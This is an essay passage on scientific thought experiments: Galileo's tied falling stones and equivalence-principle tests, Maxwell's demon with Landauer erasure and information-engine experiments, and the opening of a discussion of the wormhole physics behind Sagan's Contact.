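The philosopher Simon Blackburn's version of the argument shows what follows if we give up that premise. He imagines a heavy dumbbell whose connecting rod gets thinner until somebody cuts it. If the two balls are equal and Aristotle's proportion holds, the dumbbell falls at twice the speed of either ball alone until the last thread breaks, and then both balls suddenly slow to half their speed. Schrenk agrees that this is nearly unbelievable, but says that only experience rules it out. That seems right, because small causes sometimes have abrupt effects. One more gram can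 snap a thread, and we know only from experience that snapping it doesn't change how fast its two ends fall.

Galileo once supported the averaging premise with experience. He first used the argument in *De Motu*, an unpublished manuscript from about 1590, which El Skaf (2018) compares with the later book in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*. There he says that a piece of wood tied to an inflated bladder will fall more slowly than the wood alone but faster than the bladder alone. This is believable only because air slows the bladder so much. The everyday evidence for averaging comes from cases where the medium matters a great deal, and Galileo then applied the premise to stones, for which the medium matters very little.

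### What air does to the argument

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, consider Galileo's argument one of the best thought experiments when used to refute Aristotle, but seriously flawed when used to prove that all bodies fall at the same rate. The proof relies on a hidden assumption that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight. Norton had identified this assumption in 1996.

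Schrenk explains why refuting the claim that heavier bodies always fall faster does not prove that all bodies fall at the same rate. The refutation shows only that at least one heavier body does not fall faster. Lighter bodies might fall faster instead, or different bodies might behave differently. Repeating the argument with "slower" in place of "faster" excludes the first alternative, but excluding the second requires assuming that nature is uniform.

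This uniformity follows from the assumption that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight. Suppose also that a tied pair never falls faster than its faster member or slower than its slower one. Two stones of weight w both fall at speed S(w), so they also fall at that speed when tied together, and S(2w) = S(w). Tying on a third stone of weight w gives S(3w) = S(w) for the same reason, and so on for any number of stones. Weights of five grams and eight grams are both multiples of one gram, so they fall at the same speed. The two assumptions therefore imply Galileo's law for any two weights with a common unit, but the proof makes the law no more secure than the assumptions are.

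In air the first assumption is false. An iron ball visibly beats a wooden ball of the same size, so any argument that proved the opposite without mentioning the medium would have to contain a mistake. Size and shape affect the speed as well as weight. A ball falling through air speeds up until drag balances its weight, and its final speed is

v = √(2mg / ρCA)

where m is the ball's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, C is a number that depends mainly on shape, and A is the area the ball presents to the air. For balls of equal size, the final speed therefore grows with the square root of the mass.

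The formula also shows why it matters how two bodies are joined. In the 2004 paper that El Skaf quotes, Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare two lead balls tied side by side with the single ball made by melting them together. The table gives final speeds for balls of 1 and 8 kilograms, assuming the same C throughout and no interference between the tied balls.

| Falling body | Mass (kg) | Final speed (small ball = 1) |
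|---|---|---|
| Small lead ball | 1 | 1.00 |
| Large lead ball | 8 | 1.41 |
| Both, tied side by side | 9 | 1.34 |
| Both, melted into one ball | 9 | 1.44 |

The tied pair falls at an intermediate speed, as Galileo's averaging premise requires, and the recast ball falls faster than either original ball, as Aristotle's law requires. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different bodies. The two bodies, at the bottom of the table, have the same weight but different speeds, so speed S is not a function of weight w alone.

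Aristotle's claim that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weight is more accurate still in a thick liquid such as glycerine. Small beads of equal size sink through it at steady speeds proportional to their weight minus the weight of the liquid they displace. If the beads are much denser than the liquid, their speeds are nearly proportional to their weight alone.

Galileo greatly underestimated how far air resistance would separate a heavy cannonball from a light one. Salviati concedes that a 100-pound iron ball dropped from 100 cubits lands two finger-breadths ahead of a one-pound ball, and asks Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind that gap. The drag formula gives a gap of about a metre, but Aristotle's law requires one of more than fifty metres. The engineer Simon Stevin had already tested the law by 1605, dropping two lead balls, one ten times as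 heavy as the other, 30 feet onto a plank. He heard them land with a single sound. This refuted Aristotle's proportion without requiring anyone to decide whether two tied stones are one body.

### Bodies of different materials

Because of Galileo's proviso about specific gravity, the argument from the tied stones can't refute the theory he held in 1590. El Skaf thinks most philosophers have missed this. On that theory, a body's speed is proportional to its specific gravity minus that of the medium. Two bodies of equal size with specific gravities of 8 and 6 would fall with speeds of 4 and 2 in a medium of 4, and with speeds of 8 and 6 in a vacuum. Gold would therefore fall faster than silver even in a vacuum, which is false. Tying the two metals together doesn't produce a contradiction, though, because the pair's specific gravity lies between theirs even though it weighs more than either,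 and on the 1590 theory its speed would lie between theirs too.

By 1638 Galileo had decided that all bodies fall equally fast in a vacuum, and El Skaf shows that he reached this conclusion through arguments other than the imagined experiment. In mercury, gold sinks while lead floats, but in air a gold ball dropped from 100 cubits would land less than four fingers ahead of a copper one. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference in speed, so Galileo thought it "highly probable" that the difference would vanish in a vacuum.

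Galileo then compared a lump of lead with an inflated bladder of the same size. The longer they fall, the greater the ratio between the distances they have covered. Their specific gravities do not change as they fall, so if these caused the difference, the ratio would stay constant. He therefore attributed the difference to air resistance, which grows with speed. This is good reasoning about large effects, but a constant difference of one part in a million between lead and copper would have been far too small for him to notice.

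Only measurement can show whether bodies made of different materials fall at the same speed, because logic doesn't rule out a difference. If gravity pulled slightly harder on neutrons than on protons, relative to their mass, platinum would fall slightly faster than titanium, since neutrons make up about 60% of the particles in a platinum nucleus and about 54% in a titanium nucleus. Two lumps of platinum would still fall together whatever their weights, and platinum tied to titanium would fall at a speed in between.

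### The MICROSCOPE satellite

Einstein made the equal fall of all bodies a foundation of general relativity, under the name of the equivalence principle. Physicists keep testing it because some proposals for uniting gravity with quantum theory include very weak extra forces that would act differently on different materials. They express the result as the Eötvös ratio, after the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös:

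η = 2(a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations of two bodies in free fall. If all bodies fall alike, η is zero. Eötvös's own experiments reached a precision of 5 parts in a billion, and by the 2000s other groups had reached about 2 parts in 10 trillion.

Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, report the final result of the most precise test, as of 2022, of whether different materials fall at the same rate. The test used a French satellite that orbited the Earth from April 2016 to October 2018, carrying two pairs of nested hollow metal cylinders. One pair had an inner cylinder of platinum alloy and an outer one of titanium alloy, while both cylinders of the second pair were platinum alloy. Orbiting bodies are in free fall, so the cylinders were falling around the Earth. Electric forces held each pair in position, and the instrument measured those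 forces. If titanium and platinum fell differently, the forces would differ too, and the difference would vary at a frequency that the team could calculate from the satellite's orbit and spin. The platinum pair was a control, since any signal there would have to come from the instrument.

The satellite team also had to account for an effect that Atkinson and Peijnenburg had raised against Galileo. Gravity weakens with height, so even in a vacuum two bodies released from different heights accelerate differently. The centres of the titanium and platinum cylinders were about 20 micrometres apart along the measuring axis, which made the Earth's pull on them differ by over a thousand times the smallest effect the team could detect. But this difference varied at twice the frequency of the signal they were looking for, so they could measure and subtract it. They also cut out short disturbances,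 most of which probably came from crackling in the satellite's insulation. To make sure this wouldn't erase a real effect, they added fake signals to the data and checked that the analysis recovered them.

For titanium and platinum they found η = (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵, where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second is a limit on instrument errors, mostly due to temperature. The control pair gave (0.0 ± 1.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻¹⁵. Both results are consistent with zero. If the accelerations of two bodies differed by 3 parts in 10¹⁵ and they fell the distance from the Earth to the Moon under constant gravity, they would end up about a thousandth of a millimetre apart. Touboul and colleagues think that an improved satellite could reach 10⁻¹⁷.

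A newer experiment tested antimatter, with much less precision. In 2023 the ALPHA collaboration at CERN reported that antihydrogen atoms released from a magnetic trap fall downwards. Their acceleration was about three quarters of the normal value, with an uncertainty of about a fifth of the normal value, so it is consistent with ordinary fall. The result rules out the idea, which some physicists had taken seriously, that antimatter falls up.

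### Where the knowledge comes from

Philosophers still disagree about how Galileo's argument could teach us anything, since he made it without collecting new data. The three main accounts differ about when a thought experiment should fail.

Norton thinks thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments" whose premises come from earlier experience. In his view, the picture adds no support for the conclusion, and it would be "epistemic magic" if it did. On this account, a thought experiment fails as any argument does, through a false premise or an invalid step, and writing out the argument can reveal the fault. Norton found the assumption that weight alone matters in this way. He calls the step to Galileo's positive law "a clumsy fudge or a stumble" unless that assumption holds, as it nearly does for heavy, compact objects in thin air.

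El Skaf objects that Norton treats the details of the imagined scene as dispensable, although Galileo's argument needs the two stones to have the same material and shape. Norton can reply that any detail the argument needs is a premise, and that only the others, such as whether the large stone's speed is eight or twelve, are dispensable. The reply works, but it means that nobody can tell in advance which details are dispensable.

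James Robert Brown holds that a few thought experiments let us perceive laws of nature directly, with the mind's eye. Galileo's is his main example, and Murphy (2020), in *The Aesthetic and Literary Qualities of Scientific Thought Experiments*, quotes him calling it "the most beautiful thought experiment ever devised". In Brown's view, it refutes Aristotle's theory and makes the correct law obvious, although the law doesn't follow from old data or from logic. He accepts that such perception can go wrong, as eyesight can. If so, a thought experiment could fail even if nobody could find a fault in its premises.

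Galileo's manuscript is strong evidence against Brown's reading of this case. Around 1590 Galileo worked through the same thought experiment, with the same two bodies, and came away believing that gold falls faster than silver in a vacuum. If the experiment made the true law visible, Galileo failed to see it. Brown could reply that Galileo didn't look carefully enough, but Brown's account gives no way to tell a careful look from a careless one without doing real experiments.

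Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment*, takes a position between these two. She argues that reasoning about a particular imagined case can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same initial information could not. When people imagine the case, they draw on a practical sense of how things behave, much of which they have never put into words, and the case leads them to reorganize their beliefs around it. This explains quite well why Schrenk's defence of Aristotle is weak. Someone can maintain on logical grounds alone that tying two bodies together with a thread turns them into one and speeds them up, but this is very hard to believe when picturing the thread.

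On Gendler's account, a thought experiment should fail when our practical sense comes from circumstances that differ from the imagined ones. Simplicio makes this kind of mistake when he pictures the small stone pressing down on the large one. He has felt the weight of resting stones, but never the weight of a stone while falling beside it. Norton could describe the same mistake as a false premise, so the case doesn't show which of them is right. They disagree about whether the belief that threads make no difference was available as a premise before anyone imagined the scene.

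Fehige and Stuart (2014), in *Introduction*, say that neither Brown nor Norton has convinced many others, and describe a range of compromises. Norton's account is the most useful for checking whether a scenario is physically possible, whether or not it is the whole truth. It gives instructions for finding the fault in a thought experiment, and Norton has applied it to one version of Maxwell's demon, an imagined being that sorts molecules. Gendler sensibly warns that we should trust a mental picture less when it shows something nobody has handled.

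Another pair of thought experiments raises a further problem for Brown. Newton considered a spinning bucket in which the water climbs the sides even after it has stopped moving relative to the bucket, and concluded that the water must be rotating relative to absolute space. Einstein imagined two fluid bodies, one a sphere and the other flattened, and concluded that distant matter must cause the difference. Peijnenburg and Atkinson regard the two as essentially the same thought experiment with opposite conclusions. If such experiments let people perceive laws directly, at least one of these physicists misperceived. If they are arguments, Newton and Einstein added different premises about what could cause the fluid's shape, and Peijnenburg and Atkinson think neither premise has experimentally testable consequences.

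## Maxwell's demon: an imagined being checked against the second law

In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts the molecules of a gas into fast and slow ones. Each of the being's actions obeys the laws of mechanics, but the result conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics, one of the best-tested laws in physics. Like Galileo's tied stones, the scenario works as an argument, and physicists and philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong.

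### Heat, entropy and chance

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius stated the second law as the rule that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Lord Kelvin stated it as the rule that no engine can run in a repeating cycle whose only effect is to take heat from a source at one temperature and turn it into work. The sea contains a huge amount of heat, but a ship can't run on that heat alone, because its engine would need somewhere colder to put part of it.

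Both versions follow from the rule that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. When heat Q enters a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises by Q/T, and when heat Q leaves, it falls by Q/T. If 100 joules pass from coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) to a room at 290 kelvin (17 °C), the coffee loses 0.286 joules per kelvin and the room gains 0.345, so the total rises. If the heat flowed the other way, the total would fall, which would violate the second law.

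Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy by counting. A gas looks the same from outside under a vast number of arrangements of its molecules, and its entropy is

S = k ln Ω

where Ω is the number of arrangements that fit what an observer can see, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Entropy tends to rise because high-entropy states have far more arrangements than low-entropy ones.

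This makes the law statistical. If 100 molecules wander freely in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Even if they rearranged a billion times a second, the average wait would be about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A room contains vastly more than 100 molecules. Philip Ball writes in *The Everlasting Life of Maxwell's Demon* (Nautilus, 2026) that no physical law forbids the hot molecules in a room from gathering in a corner, but the chance is so small that it might as well be zero.

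An equation that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997 limits how often such luck can occur. Suppose a device starts in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, goes through a cycle fixed in advance, and gains work W that varies from run to run. The average of e^(W/kT) over all runs is then exactly 1, so the chance of gaining at least a given amount w in one run is at most e^(−w/kT). A gain of kT, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, can happen in at most 37% of runs. A gain a hundred times larger can happen in at most one run in 10⁴³. This limit does not apply to the demon, because its cycle is not fixed in advance but depends on what it sees.

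### The being at the door

Maxwell described the being in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait and then in *Theory of Heat* (1871). A wall with a small sliding door divides a vessel of gas into halves, A and B. The gas starts at the same temperature throughout, but its molecules move at different speeds. The being lets fast molecules pass from A to B and slow ones from B to A, so B grows hotter and A colder. An engine could then run on the difference in temperature.

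Kelvin named the being a demon three years after the book. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) explain in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* that he was thinking of the supernatural beings of Greek mythology and did not mean that it was malicious. They also describe a demon that sees only which way each molecule is moving. It lets molecules through in one direction and stops them in the other, which produces a difference in pressure.

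The historian Matthew Stanley, whom Ball quotes, thinks Maxwell was looking for a gap in physical theory that would leave room for free will. According to *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022), Maxwell himself said he invented the being for a narrower purpose, to show that the second law is statistical.

Nothing in the story breaks a law of mechanics. The molecules keep their energy, and Maxwell gave the door no mass, so moving it takes no work. Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that mechanics allows a gas to lower its entropy unaided. If every molecule reversed its velocity, the gas would retrace its history, so for each motion that raises entropy there is another that lowers it. Boltzmann's proof that entropy rises had relied on the assumption that molecules collide at random. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, regards this assumption as what makes room for the demon,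 because if the randomness only reflects human ignorance, a being who knew more could break the second law. Maxwell made the same point in his letter, writing that people could do the sorting too, "Only we can't, not being clever enough."

The letter leaves out how the being sees the molecules, how it remembers them, and what the door is made of. Most of the later debate has been about these details.

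### A door with no one to operate it

In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a demon with no mind, a trapdoor on a weak spring that opens in only one direction. Molecules arriving from A push it open and get through, while molecules arriving from B push it shut, so gas should collect in B.

The trapdoor fails because it is made of molecules too. A single molecule must be able to push it open, so the spring must be weak enough to yield to an energy of about kT. But every collision passes energy to the door, and once the door is as warm as the gas, its random motion has an energy of about kT. It then flaps open by itself about as often as molecules push it, and gas leaks back from B as fast as it enters. Richard Feynman later applied the same reasoning to a microscopic ratchet, which slips backward as often as it turns forward.

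The door would work if something kept it colder than the gas. The device would then be an ordinary engine that runs on a difference in temperature, which the second law allows. It would also work if it had a supply of energy. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues mention a molecule called rotaxane, whose random motion chemists can turn into controlled movement by shining light on it.

Earman and Norton's *Exorcist XIV* (1998) describes how physicists in the early twentieth century tried to limit the damage that constant small molecular fluctuations did to the second law. These physicists accepted that entropy can fall briefly, but maintained that nobody can exploit the falls reliably. Smoluchowski had shown this weaker claim for mechanical doors, but left open what a device that observes and then acts could do.

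### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard simplified the problem to a single molecule in a box of volume V, in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then attaches a weight to the partition, on whichever side lets the molecule's impacts lift it. The molecule pushes the partition to the end of the box, taking heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it loses. The demon then removes the partition, which returns the box to its original state.

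One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. The work in one cycle is the sum of this pressure over the expansion from V/2 to V:

W = kT ∫ dv/v = kT (ln V − ln V/2) = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the engine gains 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, in every cycle. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about a joule, or 350 billion billion cycles. The gain is the same whichever half the molecule is in, so it doesn't depend on luck. If nothing else changes, the engine breaks Kelvin's version of the second law.

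In quantum mechanics, inserting the partition takes work because it changes the energies the molecule can have, even though it may seem to squeeze the gas into half the space without any. de Oliveira Junior and colleagues go through the quantum calculation. For one molecule and a partition in the middle, the molecule returns this work as it expands, and the cycle still yields kT ln 2.

Szilard concluded that measuring the molecule's position must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes. As Kastner points out, Szilard had no physical mechanism and inferred this from the second law. Léon Brillouin proposed one in 1951. A demon that uses light to find a molecule needs a photon with an energy well above kT, since otherwise it can't tell the photon from the glow of the gas. Absorbing such a photon creates more entropy than the demon can remove. This is a good argument against a demon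 that uses light, but there may be other ways of finding a molecule.

### Erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, asked whether computing must release a minimum amount of heat, and concluded that erasing does. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and after the reset it has none. If total entropy can't fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, so they must take in at least kT ln 2 of heat. This equals the work that Szilard's engine produces in a cycle.

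In 1982 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett used this result against the demon. He argued that measurement can in principle be done without dissipating energy, because copying the molecule's position into a blank memory merges no possibilities. The molecule could be on the left or the right before the copy, and there are still only two possibilities afterward, because the memory matches the molecule. But a demon with a finite memory must eventually erase its records. The table follows one ideal cycle, with entropy in units of k ln 2 and work in units of kT ln 2, both measured from the start of the cycle.

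| After this step | Entropy of molecule and memory | Entropy of surroundings | Net work gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert partition, record the side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the molecule push the partition | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Erase the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the expansion, the molecule could be anywhere in the box again, but the memory still holds an unpredictable record. The record's entropy makes up for the entropy that the surroundings lost as heat. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) generalizes this result. The measured system can lose as much entropy as the demon measured from it, but the demon can't then clear its last copy of the record.

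The demon can therefore use blank memory as a kind of fuel. At room temperature, a perfect demon could lift the apple by a metre if it filled about 44 million one-terabyte drives with records of where the molecule was. Erasing the drives would take at least the one joule of work it took to lift the apple.

### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Bennett's solution became the standard one, but Earman and Norton (1999, part II) raised a dilemma for everyone who uses information to defeat the demon. If the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, the second law already covers them, and a principle about information adds nothing. If they don't, the defender of the second law needs a new principle, with independent support, to show that the demon must produce enough entropy to offset the reduction in the gas. Norton finds no such support in the literature. Typical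 analyses assume ordinary thermal behaviour from the outset and then work backward to the entropy that information processing must produce.

Earman and Norton also doubt that the demon can measure without creating entropy. Bennett had proposed a delicately balanced keel that tips under the molecule's pressure, showing which side the molecule is on. They reply that a keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly, just as Smoluchowski's door flaps. Norton later argued that every step at the molecular scale has to overcome such fluctuations. For a step to have 20 to 1 odds of finishing, a device must create entropy of k ln 20, or about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. If he is right, each step creates more entropy than the demon removes, and the ideal cycle in the table can't happen.

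Bennett granted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still had explanatory value. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) gives a better reason to value it. Bennett's argument reduces every demon that keeps records, whether its memory is silicon or neurons, to the question of whether anyone can erase a single bit without releasing the heat that Landauer's principle requires. If such a simple process could break the second law, violations should be common, and the paper's author knows of no serious proposal for one. The argument still relies on the second law, but only for a case where the law is easy to test.

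Other defenders have tried to prove the principle outright. *Going Round in Circles*, by James Ladyman and Katie Robertson, traces the dispute over one such proof, which they defend and Norton called unsound. Norton has also described memories that a demon could supposedly reset without the wasteful step in Bennett's procedure, in which the contents spread out irreversibly. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025), also by Kastner, sides with Norton and calls it ad hoc to insist that no trace of the old record may remain. But if a trace remains, the demon has not returned to its starting state, and a finite demon will run out of room for traces.

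Mechanics offers a partial answer that doesn't assume the second law. The equations of motion also work backward in time, so an isolated system that starts in two different states can't end in the same one. Szilard's molecule may start on the left or on the right, so the box, the demon and the surroundings can't all end up identical in both cases. Some trace of the molecule's position must survive. A demon that worked from nearly any starting state and left no trace would therefore break a law of mechanics, even though none of its individual actions would. Norton prefers an argument of this kind, based on a theorem of Joseph Liouville, to arguments about information. The argument doesn't show that the trace must be heat. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett proposed in 2011 that the spins of particles could absorb it without using energy.

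The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker still think the demon is compatible with every known principle of classical and quantum mechanics, and that erasure need not release heat. Part of the disagreement is about how to count the memory's entropy. In the table, the memory has entropy because nobody could have predicted its record. But anyone who reads the memory finds one definite record, and someone who counts only that record will conclude that total entropy fell as soon as the engine lifted its weight. Nobody has built an engine that uses this effect to run indefinitely, and whether anyone could is a separate question.

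Kastner's own answer is that measurement takes energy because of the quantum uncertainty principle, since confining a molecule more tightly spreads its momentum. But the principle sets only a minimum for the combined uncertainty in position and momentum, and molecules in a warm gas are usually far above it. For a nitrogen molecule in a box a thousandth of a millimetre wide, halving the box raises the lowest possible energy by about a billionth of kT ln 2. That increase seems far too small to stop Szilard's engine.

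### Using the law to exclude a scenario

The charge of circularity is serious if the question is whether the second law holds without exception, because the answer can't assume that it does. But someone asking whether a machine in a novel could work may assume the law, because the evidence for it comes from two centuries of engines, refrigerators and chemical reactions and doesn't depend on arguments about demons. They can conclude that the machine would fail without finding the faulty part. Physicists were confident that the demon would fail long before they agreed on why, and they have attributed its failure to the door, the measurement and the memory in turn.

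Anyone who checks an imagined device against the second law has to include everything that takes part. The entropy inside a refrigerator falls as it cools, but the heat from the coils at the back raises the entropy of the room by at least as much. With Maxwell's demon, the easiest part to leave out is the demon itself. The calculation also has to cover a complete cycle, since a device that uses up a blank memory, a cold block of metal or a charged battery can run for a while on a single source of heat. Because the law is statistical, it rules out reliable gains but allows occasional gains by chance.

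In Maxwell's story, the being gets around the second law because it sees "by simple inspection" and has no physical parts that could heat up or fill up. An author can imagine such a being, but its success shows nothing about what physical things can do. If the being has a body and a memory, ordinary thermodynamics applies to it, and the story gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

Until recently, the evidence for the second law had a weakness because almost all of it came from machines that do not detect single particles and respond to them. Physicists have built machines that can do this since 2010.

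### Turning information into work

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a demon for a pair of joined polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across. A linker molecule pinned the pair to a glass surface, and collisions with water molecules turned the pair at random. Electric fields acted like a spiral staircase: the pair had to gain about 1.1 kT of energy for each full turn upward and tended to slip down. A camera recorded the pair's angle every 44 milliseconds. If random motion had carried the pair into a chosen region, a computer shifted the fields to put a barrier behind it.

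When the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed the staircase. On average they gained 0.062 kT more energy per cycle than the fields supplied as work, and the difference came from the heat of the water. When the computer reacted slowly, the beads went down. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda had shown that the average gain can't exceed kT × I, where I is the information from the measurement. The beads were in the chosen region 5.9% of the time, so I was 0.22 per measurement, or about a third of a bit, and the beads gained 28% of the maximum.

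The beads seem to break the second law only if one leaves out the camera and the computer. Toyabe and colleagues say that the two devices consumed more energy than the beads gained. A computer that drew 100 watts would use more than 10²² times as much energy in each cycle as the beads gained.

Other laboratories have since built demons closer to Szilard's. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe an engine that replaces Szilard's molecule with a single extra electron, which can hop between two tiny pieces of metal. A detector finds the electron, and a quick voltage change traps it there. As the voltage slowly returns to its original value, the engine turns heat from the surroundings into work. It extracted about 75% of kT ln 2 per bit. In another experiment, the demon's memory is a microwave cavity attached to a superconducting circuit, and light enters the cavity only when the circuit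 is in its low-energy state. The experimenters could therefore track the memory as well as the circuit, and saw the memory take up the record as the circuit's entropy fell.

Physicists have also sorted atoms with a wall of laser light that lets them through in only one direction. *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026), which proposes a similar device for light, explains that as the atoms cross, their entropy falls while the information entropy rises. An atom scatters light as it crosses, and that light carries away a record of the crossing.

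### Measuring the cost of erasure

A French group published the first direct test of Landauer's principle in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. The group used a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water, as the bit. A laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second created two wells about a micrometre apart, and the bead represented 0 in the left well and 1 in the right.

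The barrier between the wells was initially more than 8 kT high, so the bead would have needed about 50 minutes on average to jump across by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell to drag the bead toward the left, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in, and ran it a few hundred times at each setting. Fast erasures released much more heat than Landauer's minimum, but as the team slowed the procedure, the average heat fell toward kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

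The bead ended up in the correct well in at most about 95% of runs, and this matters for the comparison. If a procedure succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.69 kT for perfect erasure but only 0.49 kT at 95%. Most failures happened while the barrier was rising again. The team therefore also counted where the bead was when the drag stopped, and by that measure strong enough drags succeeded every time.

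The levelling-off is good evidence that this way of erasing takes as much work as Landauer predicted, but it can't show that no other method takes less. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews later tests, including one that reached Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 with complete erasure and one that erased a bit with less work than that. The latter used two wells of different shapes. When a bead ends up in the wider well, its position becomes less certain, and this extra entropy offsets part of what the bit loses. The second law limits the total entropy change, and Landauer's figure applies to a bit whose two states are alike.

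### Newer demons

The demons of the 2010s mostly handled one particle at a time. *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) reports one that tracks many beads drifting in a liquid and uses their random motion to compress them without pushing on them. The beads then expand and do mechanical work. The paper also mentions proposals that kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside living cells, speeds up by using the cell's random jostling. One interpretation treats kinesin as a natural demon. Cells are full of chemical fuel and far from equilibrium, so the second law does not forbid such a speedup.

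Muruga, Ginot and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom*, exploited a memory outside the demon. They used a laser to hold a glass bead 2.7 micrometres across in a soapy liquid full of long, tangled strands. The strands take about six seconds to relax after the bead disturbs them, so they briefly hold a trace of where it has been. The camera could not see the strands, and the team proved that a single look at the bead reveals nothing about them beyond what its position implies, but that two looks can reveal more. For a bead in a single well, the most useful interval between looks was about one second.

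Even at that interval, the work they extracted from a single well stayed below the limit for a liquid without memory. That limit is the bead's average potential energy at the start. They then gave the bead two wells and waited for it to jump from the left well to the right. The barrier kept it from jumping back while the strands were still pushing on it, and the team moved the wells 360 nanometres in 1.2 seconds to collect the energy. Averaged over 100 runs, the work exceeded the limit. *Maxwell's Demon Can Extract Energy From Hidden Memories, Study Finds* (Starr, 2026) reports that the work reached up to three times the limit.

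The experiment exceeded a limit that applies only to liquids without memory, not the second law. That limit follows from Sagawa and Ueda's more general one when the bead's position is the only relevant information. Measuring the bead twice also provides information about the strands, which adds a second term to I and raises the general limit. Sarah Loos, who developed the theory for the study, says in idw's *Helping the demon to extract work* (2026) that physicists now resolve the paradox by giving information a thermodynamic value. Earman and Norton would ask what supports that value apart from the second law. The experiment doesn't answer that question, because its theory assumes a bead and liquid in ordinary thermal equilibrium.

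Nobody has yet made a demon that does anything useful. Starr notes that the 2026 team did not build a machine that performs a task, and a demon's cameras and lasers use far more energy than the beads yield. Using a blank memory as fuel may have better prospects. Brinkman (2026), in *Making information engines do useful work*, proposes batteries that store energy as information. They would use topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surfaces but not inside.

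## The wormhole in Carl Sagan's Contact: what the journey would require

Physicists can start from an event in a story and calculate what would have to exist for it to happen, whereas with Maxwell's demon they started from a machine and asked whether a law forbids it. The best-known example began in the summer of 1985, when the astronomer Carl Sagan sent a draft of his novel *Contact* to Kip Thorne, a gravity specialist at the California Institute of Technology, and asked for help with the physics. In the novel, five people travel from Earth to the star Vega, 25 light years away, in less than an hour. Thorne later recalled that the draft used a black hole for the trip. He suggested a wormhole instead, a tunnel with mouths in two distant places, and Sagan wrote it into the proofs.

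Thorne and his student Michael Morris then published the calculation for teachers of relativity in *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel* (1988), which examines what kind of matter would hold such a tunnel open. *Contact* is a real case of a novel whose central device went to a specialist before printing, although the specialist redesigned it instead of approving or rejecting it.

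### Why a black hole won't do

A black hole's gravity pulls harder on the nearer parts of a body, so a traveller's head and feet accelerate at different rates. At the horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, this tidal effect is stronger for smaller black holes. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would pull a two-metre person apart there with about two billion times the Earth's gravity. To have a chance of reaching the horizon alive, the traveller would need a black hole of more than about 10,000 solar masses, with a horizon over 100,000 kilometres around.

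A black hole's horizon also lets things in but not out, so nobody could emerge from a second black hole at the other end. The exit would have to be something like a white hole, a solution of Einstein's equations that things can leave but not enter. White holes are extremely unstable. Stray light falling toward one gains energy so fast that it turns the surface into an ordinary horizon, in about a second for a white hole of 10,000 solar masses.

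The equations for a rotating black hole contain tunnels to other regions of space, which made such black holes popular with science fiction writers. But physicists have shown only that a collapsing star settles into this solution outside its horizon, so they have no reason to expect a tunnel inside. If a tunnel did form, infalling light would gain energy and almost certainly seal it.

The idea of wormholes dates to 1916, when the Viennese physicist Ludwig Flamm noticed that Karl Schwarzschild's solution for a non-rotating mass describes one. Its throat, the narrowest part, opens from nothing, widens and closes again so quickly that even light can't get through. The tidal forces there are as strong as those at a black hole's horizon.

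### Working backward from the traveller

Morris and Thorne wanted a wormhole with no horizon, so that people could travel both ways. The trip should take less than a year for both the traveller and those waiting at home, and neither the acceleration nor the tidal forces should exceed about one Earth gravity. The matter should be physically reasonable, and the wormhole should be stable and possible to assemble. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that the wormhole is spherical and doesn't change with time.

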